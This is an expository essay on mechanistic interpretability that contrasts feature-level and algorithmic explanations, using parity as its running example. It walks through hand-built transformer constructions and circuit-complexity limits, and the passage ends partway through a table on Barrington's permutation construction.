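# Algorithmic and feature-level explanations of what neural networks compute

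## What are a feature-level explanation and an algorithmic explanation?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Its developers choose the form of the function and a training procedure, which sets the weights through many small corrections on example data. Nobody writes down how the network should do its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network works by studying its internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces its concerns back to Minsky and Papert's 1969 study of which functions a given type of network can represent.

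Researchers explain what a neural network computes in two broad ways. In a feature-level explanation, they name the properties of the input that the network represents internally, state which are active on a given input, and describe how the active ones strengthen or weaken each other and the output. In an algorithmic explanation, they name the quantities the network computes on the way to its answer, the operations that produce each quantity, and the order of those operations. Davies and Khakzar (2024) draw nearly the same distinction in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, between "semantic interpretation," which concerns what a network represents, and "algorithmic interpretation," which concerns the operations it performs on those representations.

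Parity is a small problem that makes the difference easy to see. The parity of a bit string is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For example, 10110 contains three ones, so its parity is 1. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so a network that ignores even one bit will be right on exactly half of all strings of a given length, no better than guessing.

### Inside a transformer

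Today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text in a language model and could be single bits in a network trained on parity. The network has a vector, or list of numbers, for each position and updates it layer by layer. The numbers a network computes on a particular input are its activations. They change with the input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

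*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running total. The vector at each position starts as an embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token there. Each layer computes a result from the current vectors and adds it to them. The total so far, meaning the embedding plus the outputs of all previous layers, is called the residual stream. A layer can affect later layers only through the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear map turns the residual stream into a score for each possible output.

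Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head first computes a value vector v_j = W_V x_j from the residual stream x_j at each position j, where W_V is a matrix of learned weights. For position i it then takes a weighted average of these:

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

The attention weights A_ij are positive and add up to one, and the network computes them separately for each input. Another matrix, W_O, converts r_i into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position i. If a head gives all five positions of 10110 equal weight, and the value at each position is the bit, the weighted sum is 3/5, the fraction of ones. Constructions that compute parity by counting start from this fraction.

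Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. Each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the layer's neurons. Computing parity requires a nonlinear step somewhere, because the answer alternates between 0 and 1 as the number of ones increases, and no weighted sum of the bits does that.

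### Features, superposition and learned circuits

A feature, in the usual sense, is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activations. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is active. Most researchers look for directions because looking for properties in single neurons has worked less well than early researchers hoped. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report the same of attention heads in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

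Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes refers to a component inside the model, such as a direction, and sometimes to a property in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. The two senses lead to different research questions, namely which contents a model represents and which vehicle carries a given content. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a purely geometric sense, in which any subspace of the representation counts as a feature and its meaning has to be established separately.

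A vector of d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. Superposition means representing more than d features in such a vector. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with colours in two dimensions. If red is (1,0), blue is (0,1) and purple is (1,1), three features share two dimensions. The features then interfere with each other. An activation of (1,1) could mean either purple or both red and blue, and a purely red input also registers at about 0.7 along the purple direction.

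Such confusions stay rare as long as few features are active at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on synthetic data to find out when superposition occurs. When the input features were sparse, the networks represented more of them than a linear model could, but a nonlinear function was needed to filter out the interference. Larger vectors can represent far more features, because the number of directions *almost* at right angles to one another grows exponentially with d.

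Recovering features from a layer is harder than storing them in it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews theoretical models of this problem. For a single linear map to recover every combination of nonzero features, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number of nonzero features. If recovery instead searches for a sparse combination that fits, the width needs to grow only in proportion to that number. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to attempt this kind of recovery on real networks. In early 2025, Sharkey and colleagues considered it unclear whether superposition is a true account of what networks do or only a useful one. They also found no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

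Features act on each other through the weights. A learned circuit is the part of a trained network that carries out one behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats the whole network as a graph of units and weighted connections, and defines a circuit as the smallest subgraph that carries out the behaviour. A well-known example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it finds the earlier "Durs" and raises the probability of "ley".

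"Circuit" has an older, unrelated meaning in complexity theory. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that computes a function of a fixed number of bits. Theorists use such circuits, which don't have to be trained or found inside a model, to prove what can and cannot be computed with limited resources.

### Algorithms and Marr's levels

An algorithm has intermediate variables, operations that compute each variable from others, and an order for those operations. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) describes an algorithmic account as one that identifies the mediating states between a system's input and output, and the transitions from one state to the next.

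Several algorithms compute the parity of a bit string. One adds up the bits and then tests whether the sum is odd. On 10110, its intermediate variable is the sum, 3. Another starts from 0, reads the string from left to right and flips its current value at every 1. On 10110, that value runs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last value is the answer. The additions can all happen at the same time, whereas each step of the flipping procedure needs the result of the step before. Both algorithms give the right answer on every string, so we can't tell from correct outputs alone which of them a network runs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards for explanations. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

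Much of the discussion of what counts as an explanation draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels for studying an information-processing system. The computational level covers what problem the system solves, such as parity. The algorithmic level covers which representations and procedure it uses, such as a sum followed by a test. The implementation level covers how a physical system carries this out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the levels with bird flight, using aerodynamics for the computational level, patterns of flapping and soaring for the algorithmic level, and muscles, bones and feathers for the implementation level.

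An algorithmic explanation belongs at Marr's middle level by definition, but researchers disagree about where features belong. Davies and Khakzar also put them at the middle level, because Marr's name for it included representations. Ku and colleagues list sparse autoencoders, learned circuits and activation patching under implementation, in the same row as recordings from single neurons in the brain, although they add that the levels are harder to separate in neural networks. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) also places the strength of mechanistic interpretability at the implementation level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take that level to contain only matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them. We already know essentially everything about those, so anything left for interpretability to discover must be at a higher level.

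Much of this disagreement comes from the two senses of "feature." A direction in activation space is part of the network's machinery, and finding one is a bit like finding a neuron. Saying that the direction stands for "three ones in the string" is a further claim about representation, which Marr placed at the middle, algorithmic level. On this reading, a feature-level explanation is partly algorithmic, because it describes the representations but not the procedure that uses them.

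### One string, two explanations

Suppose a transformer has learned to output the parity of bit strings, and its input is 10110. Here is an invented but typical feature-level explanation. At the final position, the feature "exactly three ones" is strongly active, "exactly two ones" is weakly active, and "the last bit is 0" is active. The three-ones feature raises the score for the output 1, the two-ones feature lowers it slightly, and the last-bit feature hardly affects it, so the network outputs 1.

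An algorithmic explanation of the same run could be shorter: the network adds up the bits to get 3, tests whether the sum is odd, and outputs 1 because it is.

With the algorithmic explanation, a reader can predict the output for longer strings, even one of a thousand bits. For 1011010110, which is the first string written twice, the sum will be 6 and the output 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be "runnable", detailed enough that someone could turn them into working code, and this one is. A reader can also guess where the network will make mistakes. If it cannot represent large sums precisely enough to tell 500 from 501, its accuracy should fall on long strings.

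The feature-level explanation doesn't let the reader predict the network's answer for a string with six ones. The three-ones feature should be inactive on that string, and the explanation doesn't specify what is active instead. A researcher could examine the network again and find a six-ones feature, but that would be a new observation, not a prediction. If researchers kept doing this for other counts, the explanation would become a table of counts and answers that ended at the largest count anyone had examined.

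The feature-level explanation does support other kinds of predictions. On 1000100100, which has ten bits and three ones, the three-ones feature should be active and push the output towards 1. Suppressing that feature on 10110 should weaken or reverse the network's answer. And if the two-ones feature is often active on strings with three ones, the network is likely to make mistakes where that feature has the most influence, which someone who knew only the algorithm would have no reason to expect.

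The usefulness of a feature-level explanation also depends heavily on which features the researcher finds. If the one that mattered had been "the number of ones is odd", the explanation would cover strings of every length. But it would explain very little, because that feature is the answer itself, and both a network that adds and a network that flips could contain it.

### Probing and activation patching

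The algorithmic level is the hardest of the three to get evidence about because, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains, many algorithms fit the same behaviour, and looking at neural activity alone rarely reveals how the parts are organised.

Probing tests for an association between a network's activations and a quantity of interest. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at one place, and labels each input with the quantity, such as the number of ones. The researcher then trains a probe, a small classifier or regression, to predict the label from the activations, and checks it on new inputs. Success shows that the quantity can be recovered from that place, but not that the network uses it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, in which a chatbot declines a request. They argue that a successful probe justifies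 saying that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal.

In the parity example, a successful probe for the number of ones doesn't show that the network counts them. In a collection of strings of different lengths, longer strings tend to have more ones, so the probe may be detecting length. The probe can also do the counting itself. Researchers often prefer linear probes because they are too simple to compute much on their own, but even a linear probe can add bits. If the activations store the five bits separately, it will find the count even if the network never computes it. A failed probe doesn't show that a property is absent either, since a linear probe can miss a property that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probing is good only for generating hypotheses, which researchers then need to test by intervention.

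Activation patching is one such intervention. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the activations at some place from one run into the other, lets the rest of the network run, and checks whether the output changes. In Sharkey and colleagues' example, the prompts ask for the capital of France and the capital of Italy. If a patch from the Italy run changes "Paris" to "Rome", the patched component carries something that the difference between the answers depends on. The experiment doesn't provide information about what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

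The string 10110 has three ones, and 10010 has two. Suppose that copying one layer's activations at the final position from the run on 10010 into the run on 10110 changes the output from 1 to 0. Something in those activations matters, but it could be the count of ones, the parity or just the middle bit, since the strings differ in all three. Other pairs of strings can rule out the middle bit. No pair can separate count from parity by a change of output alone, because two strings with different parity always have different counts. A probe can help by testing whether the activations distinguish three ones from five. If they do, they hold more than the parity.

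Patching can show that a component is involved without showing whether another component would have had the same effect. Davies and Khakzar cite cases in which disabling randomly chosen circuits did about as much damage as disabling the circuit researchers had identified. A patch that has no effect is only weak evidence that the component isn't involved, because another component may carry the same information. Patching results also cover only the inputs tested.

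Probing and intervention together give a reasonable standard for claims about features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt this standard from the philosopher Harding. It requires that the activations carry information about the property, that the network perform worse once a researcher removes this information, and that patching the information into the wrong input make the network treat that input as if it had the property. Probing provides evidence about the first requirement, and intervention about the other two. An algorithmic claim also covers the links between variables. If a researcher changes the sum inside the network from 3 to 4, the result of the oddness test has to change, but if the sum goes from 3 to 5, the result has to stay the same. Causal abstraction, a formal relation between a network and a simpler algorithm, makes this requirement precise.

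## How can a transformer compute parity by counting?

A transformer can compute parity with only two layers. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) chose every weight of such a network by hand and proved it gives the right answer on strings of any length. The network counts the ones, marks the position whose number equals the count, and tests whether that position is odd or even.

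Going through positions gets around a limit of feed-forward layers. Attention easily computes the share of ones, but the next step has to turn that share into an answer that flips with each additional one. A feed-forward layer with a fixed number of neurons computes a function made of a limited number of straight pieces, so it cannot alternate a thousand times for a string of a thousand bits.

Chiang and Cholak started from a design that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published in 1986 for a feed-forward network without attention. For strings of five bits, its first layer has five neurons. Each adds up all the bits, and neuron j outputs 1 if the total is at least j and 0 otherwise. The output layer adds the values of the odd-numbered neurons and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. On 10110, neurons 1, 2 and 3 output 1, and 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd. A network built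 this way works for only one string length, and strings of a thousand bits need a thousand neurons in the first layer.

A longer string gives a transformer more positions, and the same feed-forward layer runs at each one. Chiang and Cholak therefore use positions in place of the neurons, and each position compares the count with its own number.

### Following 10110 through the network

The network's input is a start token at position 0 followed by the five bits at positions 1 to 5, and its answer appears at the start token. The length n includes the start token, so n = 6 here. The count k is 3 in this example, but for a five-bit string it can be anything from 0 to 5, so there is exactly one position for each possible count.

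Every position starts with five numbers. Three indicate whether the token is a 0, a 1 or the start token. The fourth is the position as a fraction of the length, i/n. The fifth is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. The layers fill in four more numbers.

In the first attention layer, one head gives all six positions equal weight. It averages the "token is 1" entries to get k/n = 3/6 and the "start token" entries to get 1/n = 1/6. Every position now holds both averages.

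**First feed-forward layer.** At each position i, three neurons compute

max(0, k − i − 1)/n, max(0, k − i)/n and max(0, k − i + 1)/n.

The layer then adds the first and third values and subtracts twice the second. At position 3 the values are 0, 0 and 1/6, so the result is 1/6. The result is 0 at every other position. At positions 4 and 5 all three values are 0, and at positions 0, 1 and 2 the terms cancel. At position 2, for example, the values are 0, 1/6 and 2/6, and 0 + 2/6 − 2 × 1/6 = 0.

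**Second attention layer.** Two heads collect the marks at the start token. One gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions. A constant c, which can be any positive number, sets how much more. With c = 1, the first head gives each odd position a weight of about 0.294 and each even position about 0.040, and the second head does the reverse. The network subtracts the second head's average from the first's:

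s = (0.294 − 0.040)/6 ≈ 0.042.

A positive s means the mark is at an odd position. The output layer converts s into a probability of about 0.511 that the parity is 1, and any probability above one half counts as a 1.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Position as a fraction, i/n | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Even (+1) or odd (−1) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
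| Share of ones, k/n | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight in the "odd" head | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Weight in the "even" head | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

If we flip the middle bit to get 10010, the count falls to 2 and the mark moves to position 2. Then s is −0.042, the probability is about 0.489, and the answer is 0.

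The network determines whether the count is odd from the position whose number equals the count. The position encoding already marks each position as odd or even, so no layer divides the count by two and takes the remainder.

The network does contain an "exactly three ones" feature at position 3, where the number that holds the mark is nonzero exactly when the string has three ones. At position 4, the same direction is nonzero exactly when the string has four ones. A researcher who pooled activations from all positions would therefore find one direction that doesn't correspond to a fixed count. A researcher could also mistake the share of ones for the count, because a probe trained on five-bit strings could read the count from it. That probe would fail on other lengths, since three ones give 3/6 in a five-bit string but 3/12 in an eleven-bit string.

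### Correct answers with little confidence

Chiang and Cholak's network made no mistakes when tested on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its confidence shrinks quickly as strings get longer. When n is even, s is 2 tanh(c)/n² for odd counts and −2 tanh(c)/n² for even counts. For a string of 999 bits with c = 1, the probability of the right answer is about 0.5000004. Michael Hahn had proved in 2020 that such a loss of confidence is unavoidable for a broad class of transformers, because each bit has less influence on the output as the string gets longer.

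Layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector so that its entries have a fixed spread, can avoid this problem. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that removes everything except s and −s, and normalization then scales these to a fixed size, however small they were. This works only if ε, a small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by almost zero, is exactly zero. With an ordinary ε, confidence still falls as strings get longer.

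### Counting in one layer

One layer is enough if the network can grow with the length of the string. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language and a compiler that turns its programs into transformer weights. In one of its parity programs, a head divides its attention equally among the start token and all the ones. On 10110, the start token receives 1/4 of the attention. The feed-forward layer uses this fraction to compute the number of ones, 4 − 1 = 3, and then looks up whether 3 is odd.

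The lookup needs an entry for every count that might occur, so the layer must be wider for longer strings. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar one-layer solution. Both are consistent with the later proof that no single-layer transformer of fixed size can compute parity. Chiang and Cholak's two-layer transformer uses the same weights for every length, although its position encoding still has to change.

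### Two procedures that don't count

The first alternative keeps a running bit and flips it at every 1. Shaw and colleagues compile this procedure too. Each position starts with its own bit, and the first position counts as finished. In every layer, the next unfinished position combines its bit with the finished result on its left. The combined value is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. On 10110, the stored values change like this:

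| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| After layer 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

All layers share the same weights. In a version that uses only relative positions (such as "one token to the left"), the network stores four binary variables at each position and updates them with only seven rules. Shaw and colleagues contrast this network with Chiang and Cholak's, which always has two layers but has to store its numbers more precisely as strings get longer. The network that keeps a running bit needs no extra precision, but it needs about one layer per input bit.

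The second alternative combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one bit remains. For 10110, the pairs (1,0) and (1,1) give 1 and 0, and the last 0 is left over. The second round combines the 1 and 0 into 1, and the third combines that 1 with the leftover 0 to give the answer, 1.

Liu and colleagues prove that a tree of this kind works for any system with finitely many states. The tree combines instructions instead of states. For parity, a 1 is the instruction "flip" and a 0 is "leave alone", and two flips combine into "leave alone". How the instructions are grouped doesn't change their combined effect, so the network can process many groups at once. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) gives an explicit version for addition modulo any whole number, and parity is addition modulo 2. Its formulas give three layers for five bits and ten for a thousand. Each position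 holds four numbers and the feed-forward width is 14, for any input length.

| | Counting | Running bit | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers for 5 bits | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Layers for 1,000 bits | 2 | 999 | 10 |
| Stored variables | share of ones, then a mark at position k | parity so far, and which positions are finished | parity of each block |
| Features after the first layer | "the count equals this position's number" | "the first two bits contain an odd number of ones" | the same for every pair of bits |
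| Features halfway through a long string | none, as there are only two layers | "the first half contains an odd number of ones" | "this block contains an odd number of ones", for many blocks |
| Feature after the last layer | "odd" | "odd" | "odd" |

All three networks end with the same feature, so probing or patching the last layer would not reveal which procedure a network runs.

Earlier layers would show which algorithm a network uses. The strings 10110 and 11100 contain the same bits in a different order, so in the counting network both give a share of 0.5 and a mark at position 3. In the running-bit network, the running bit after two bits is 1 for the first string and 0 for the second, and the tree network computes the same two values for the first pair. The running-bit and tree networks are harder to tell apart because both have the feature "the first two bits contain an odd number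 of ones", but only the tree network also computes the parity of bits 3 and 4 on their own.

### Removing the unrealistic assumptions

Chiang and Cholak's position encoding, i/n, depends on the length of the string. How much this matters depends partly on convention. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of techniques for building transformers by hand, allows position encodings and numerical precision to vary with length. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, consider this dependence a disadvantage because the encoding has to be reset for longer inputs. They use a fixed encoding instead, but add a third layer.

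The first layer of Kozachinskiy and Steifer's transformer computes the length-dependent numbers that the later layers need. To compute a function f(n) of the length n, they give position i the number i·f(i) − (i − 1)·f(i − 1). Over the whole string, these numbers sum to n·f(n) because the other terms cancel, so a uniform average gives f(n).

The second layer averages the bits with unequal weights. Each 1 gets a weight of 1 and each 0 gets α/n, where α is 1/100. There is no start token in this construction, so for 10110 we have n = 5, and the average is

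3/(3 + 2 × 0.002) ≈ 0.99867.

This falls short of 1 by about 0.00133. In general the shortfall is close to α/k − α/n. The odd-looking weights help because they put the count and the length in separate terms, so a position can compare itself with the count using only 1/i, which doesn't depend on the length. For positions 1 to 5, α/i − α/n is 0.008, 0.003, 0.00133, 0.0005 and 0, so position 3 matches the shortfall. The full construction also includes a small correction term. The third layer concentrates its attention on the matching position and reads whether that position is odd or even. A string without any ones matches no position, so the network checks for that case separately.

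In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) say this version still has two drawbacks. Nothing limits how fast the position encoding grows, and every position needs access to the whole string. Most language models use causal masking, under which a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also describe a two-layer construction by Yang and colleagues that works with causal masking and needs no position encoding beyond a special start token. But it relies on two things that standard training methods can't use: setting ε to zero, and hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions.

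Kozachinskiy and colleagues' own construction has four layers and avoids all of these assumptions. It uses ordinary softmax attention, which gives every position some weight, and no layer normalization. Its position encoding does not depend on input length and grows no faster than a polynomial. The decisive attention steps happen at the last position, which can attend to the whole string with or without causal masking.

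The main calculation works only if the string contains at least one 1 and a small enough share of its bits are ones. The first layer therefore splits the string into a fixed, even number of sparser strings. Each keeps the bits at regularly spaced positions, has zeros elsewhere, and receives one additional 1. Because the number of additional ones is even, they don't affect the overall parity. The remaining three layers compute the parities of all the sparse strings in parallel and combine them. For each sparse string, the position equal to its number of ones gets a higher attention score than any other, by a margin that grows at least as fast as n⁶, so softmax attention puts almost all its weight there.

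"Realistic" still has limits here. The encoding includes i¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ at position 1,000, and the proof treats activations as exact real numbers.

The same algorithmic explanation fits the two-, three- and four-layer networks that Chiang, Cholak, Kozachinskiy and their co-authors built. Each network measures how many ones there are, finds the position with that number, and reads whether it is odd or even. The features differ, though. For 10110, Chiang and Cholak's network stores 0.5 where Kozachinskiy and Steifer's stores 0.99867, so a probe trained on one would be useless on the other. The four-layer network has no single count, only a count for each sparse string.

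### Hand-built networks and training

People chose the weights of all these networks, directly or through a compiler. The constructions prove that a transformer can compute parity in these ways, but training may find a different procedure or none. Chiang and Cholak tried to train transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encoding as the one they constructed, but the networks did not learn parity with these settings or many others.

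They trace part of the difficulty to the weight that computes k/n, which should be 1. If it were 1.1, a string with ten ones would produce a mark at position 11, giving the wrong answer. A weight of 1.01 would cause the same error with a hundred ones. The network's error therefore swings rapidly up and down as this weight moves away from 1. Training adjusts weights by following the local slope of the error, which can easily point away from the solution here, even when the weight is already close to it.

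## What does circuit complexity say about the algorithms a transformer can run?

Hand-built networks prove that a transformer can run certain procedures. Proving that no transformer of a given kind can compute a function is harder, because the proof has to cover every possible setting of the weights. Theorists usually do this by showing that Boolean circuits of limited size and depth can simulate these transformers, which means the transformers cannot compute anything that those circuits cannot.

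### AC0, TC0 and NC1

A Boolean circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input bit to the output, which measures running time if all gates on a level work at once. Each circuit handles a single input length, so theorists study families with one circuit per length and ask how size and depth grow with length. In the three classes below, size grows at most polynomially.

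| Class | Gates | Depth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND and OR with any number of inputs, NOT | constant | Are there two ones in a row? |
| TC0 | threshold gates with any number of inputs | constant | Are more than half the bits ones? (majority) |
| NC1 | AND and OR with two inputs, NOT | proportional to the logarithm of the length | Where do five objects end up after a series of moves? |

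An AC0 circuit can check whether a bit string contains two ones in a row by using an AND gate for each pair of neighbouring bits and one OR gate that combines their outputs. The circuit's depth is two, however long the string is.

A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1 or, in the other version, if at most k are, where k is fixed. AND, OR and NOT are special cases. An AND gate with m inputs is "at least m", an OR gate is "at least 1", and a NOT gate is "at most 0" with a single input. TC0 therefore contains everything in AC0 and has counting as a basic operation, so it can compute majority with one gate.

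Three levels of threshold gates can compute parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of 1s. For five-bit strings, the first level has six gates, which test whether the number of 1s is "at least 1", "at most 1", "at least 3", "at most 3", "at least 5" and "at most 5". The second level combines them in pairs into "exactly 1", "exactly 3" and "exactly 5", and the third is an OR gate that outputs 1 if any of these holds. On 10110 only "exactly 3" holds, so the output is 1. Longer strings need more gates, about 1.5 per bit, but no more levels.

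In an NC1 circuit, each extra level can at most double the number of bits that affect the output, so a function that depends on a thousand bits needs at least ten levels. NC1 contains TC0 because two-input gates can add n bits and compare the total with a threshold k in logarithmic depth.

AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0. Parity is in TC0, and in the early 1980s Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved that it is not in AC0. Whether TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1 is a much harder question, and some of the best-known claims about what transformers cannot do depend on the answer.

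### Heads that read a single position

The early results concern a simplified transformer in which each attention head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that such a transformer, with a fixed number of layers, cannot compute parity on long strings.

Hahn borrowed random restriction, a method from the work on AC0 that fixes some input bits and leaves the others open. An AND gate outputs 0 if any of its inputs is 0, so fixing a few bits also fixes the output of most large gates. The method works similarly on attention heads that read one position, because well-chosen fixed bits can make these heads attend to those bits instead of the rest of the input.

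*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version. If the input string is long enough, we can fix, say, 10% of its bits so that every activation depends on at most c of the remaining bits. The bound c depends on the number of layers, heads and token types, but not on the length of the string. Parity depends on all the remaining bits, so if there are more than c of them, the network must get some string wrong.

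The output of an attention head that reads a single position can still depend on the whole input string, because every bit can influence which position the head reads. For instance, one head can compute the AND of a thousand bits by attending to a 0 if there is one.

In 2022 Hao and colleagues extended Hahn's result by showing that transformers of this kind can compute only functions in AC0, so they cannot compute majority either.

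### Heads that average

Ordinary attention heads average over positions instead. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that transformers with averaging heads lie in TC0 if each value in the network is limited to a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length. For a thousand tokens, ten bits are enough to identify any position, but a small multiple of ten bits cannot hold the whole input.

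Under this assumption, a feed-forward layer at one position takes at most c log n bits as input, for some constant c. These bits have at most about nᶜ possible values, so a circuit can store the right output for each in a table of polynomial size. Attention adds up n short numbers, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth, and then divides one short number by another, which a circuit can also do with a table. Since the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit has constant depth.

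An earlier result placed a related type of transformer in *non-uniform* TC0, where the circuit for each input length can be chosen separately. This freedom lets non-uniform families solve even some problems that no computer program can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal's result is for uniform TC0, where a single program with very little memory can write out the circuit for any length. A uniform family is closer to what people normally mean by an algorithm, because one finite description covers all inputs.

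TC0 contains parity, so the bound is consistent with the hand-built networks that count. The bound is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that such networks exist. Results of this kind also depend heavily on the assumed architecture. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists position encodings, causal masking, layer normalization and numerical precision among the choices that matter.

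### Why one layer is too few for parity

TC0 allows any constant depth, so it does not settle how many layers parity requires. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that a single layer of fixed size is too few. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flipping changes the output, averaged over all strings of length n:

as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_x s_x(f),

where s_x(f) is the number of such bits in the string x.

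Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the average sensitivity of parity is n, the highest possible value. Majority is much less sensitive. On five bits, a single flip can change the majority only if the string has two or three ones. Of the 32 strings, 20 do, and in each of them flipping any one of three bits changes the majority, which gives an average of 60/32, or about 1.9. For strings of 1,001 bits, the average sensitivity is 1,001 for parity and only about 25 for majority.

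Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer is at most √n times a power of log n. The proof starts at the last position, where the network produces its answer. Treat the last bit as fixed. With one layer, each other bit then affects only its own term in the weighted sum and its own term in the total weight. Every number that a head delivers therefore has the form

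(a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ) / (b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ),

a ratio of two linear expressions in the bits.

The feed-forward layer and the output scores then perform a fixed amount of arithmetic on a fixed number of these ratios. A classical theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg therefore implies that the network outputs 1 exactly when a certain combination of polynomial inequalities in the bits holds. Neither the number of inequalities nor their degree grows with n. Daniel Kane proved in 2014 that the truth of one such inequality has an average sensitivity of at most √n times a power of log n. Flipping a bit can change the network's answer only if it changes the truth of at least one inequality, so the network's average sensitivity obeys a bound of the same form, which is smaller than n for long strings.

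The proof works for exact real numbers, any position encoding and any fixed number of heads. It leaves little room for improvement, because a one-layer transformer can compute majority, whose average sensitivity grows like √n. The transformer does this by averaging the bits and comparing the average with one half. Some older methods for one-layer transformers divide the input between two people and measure how many bits they have to exchange. These methods give no useful bound for parity, because one person only has to send one bit, the parity of their part.

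### Rearranging five objects

Parity amounts to tracking whether two objects end up swapped, where each 1 in the input swaps them and each 0 leaves them in place. The order of the swaps doesn't matter, so counting them is enough. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, called permutations, and the result of applying several permutations in a row usually depends on their order. Following the objects through a sequence of permutations is a standard example of state tracking.

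In *Rational Transductors*, Mohri (2026) cites this problem as NC1-complete, meaning that it belongs to NC1 and that a very simple translation turns any other problem in NC1 into it. Membership is easy to show, because a circuit can combine the permutations in a tree, as the tree network does for parity, and each combination takes a small circuit of fixed size.

David Barrington proved the harder part in the 1980s. He converted a circuit into a list of instructions such as "if bit 7 is 1, apply this permutation to the five objects". The whole list leaves every object in place if the circuit outputs 0, and moves all five in a single cycle if it outputs 1.

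A single input bit takes one instruction. For a NOT gate, Barrington adds a fixed instruction that undoes the cycle, so the objects move only when the original output is 0. For an AND gate, suppose list P represents one input with the cycle σ, and list Q represents the other with the cycle τ. Barrington's new list runs P, then Q, then the reverse of P, then the reverse of Q. If either list has no effect, the other cancels with its reverse. If both have an effect, the objects go through σ, τ, the reverse of σ and the reverse of τ. The next table shows their movements for σ = 1→2→3→4→5→1 and τ = 1→3→5→4→2→1.

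| Object | Start | After σ | After τ | After undoing σ | After undoing τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

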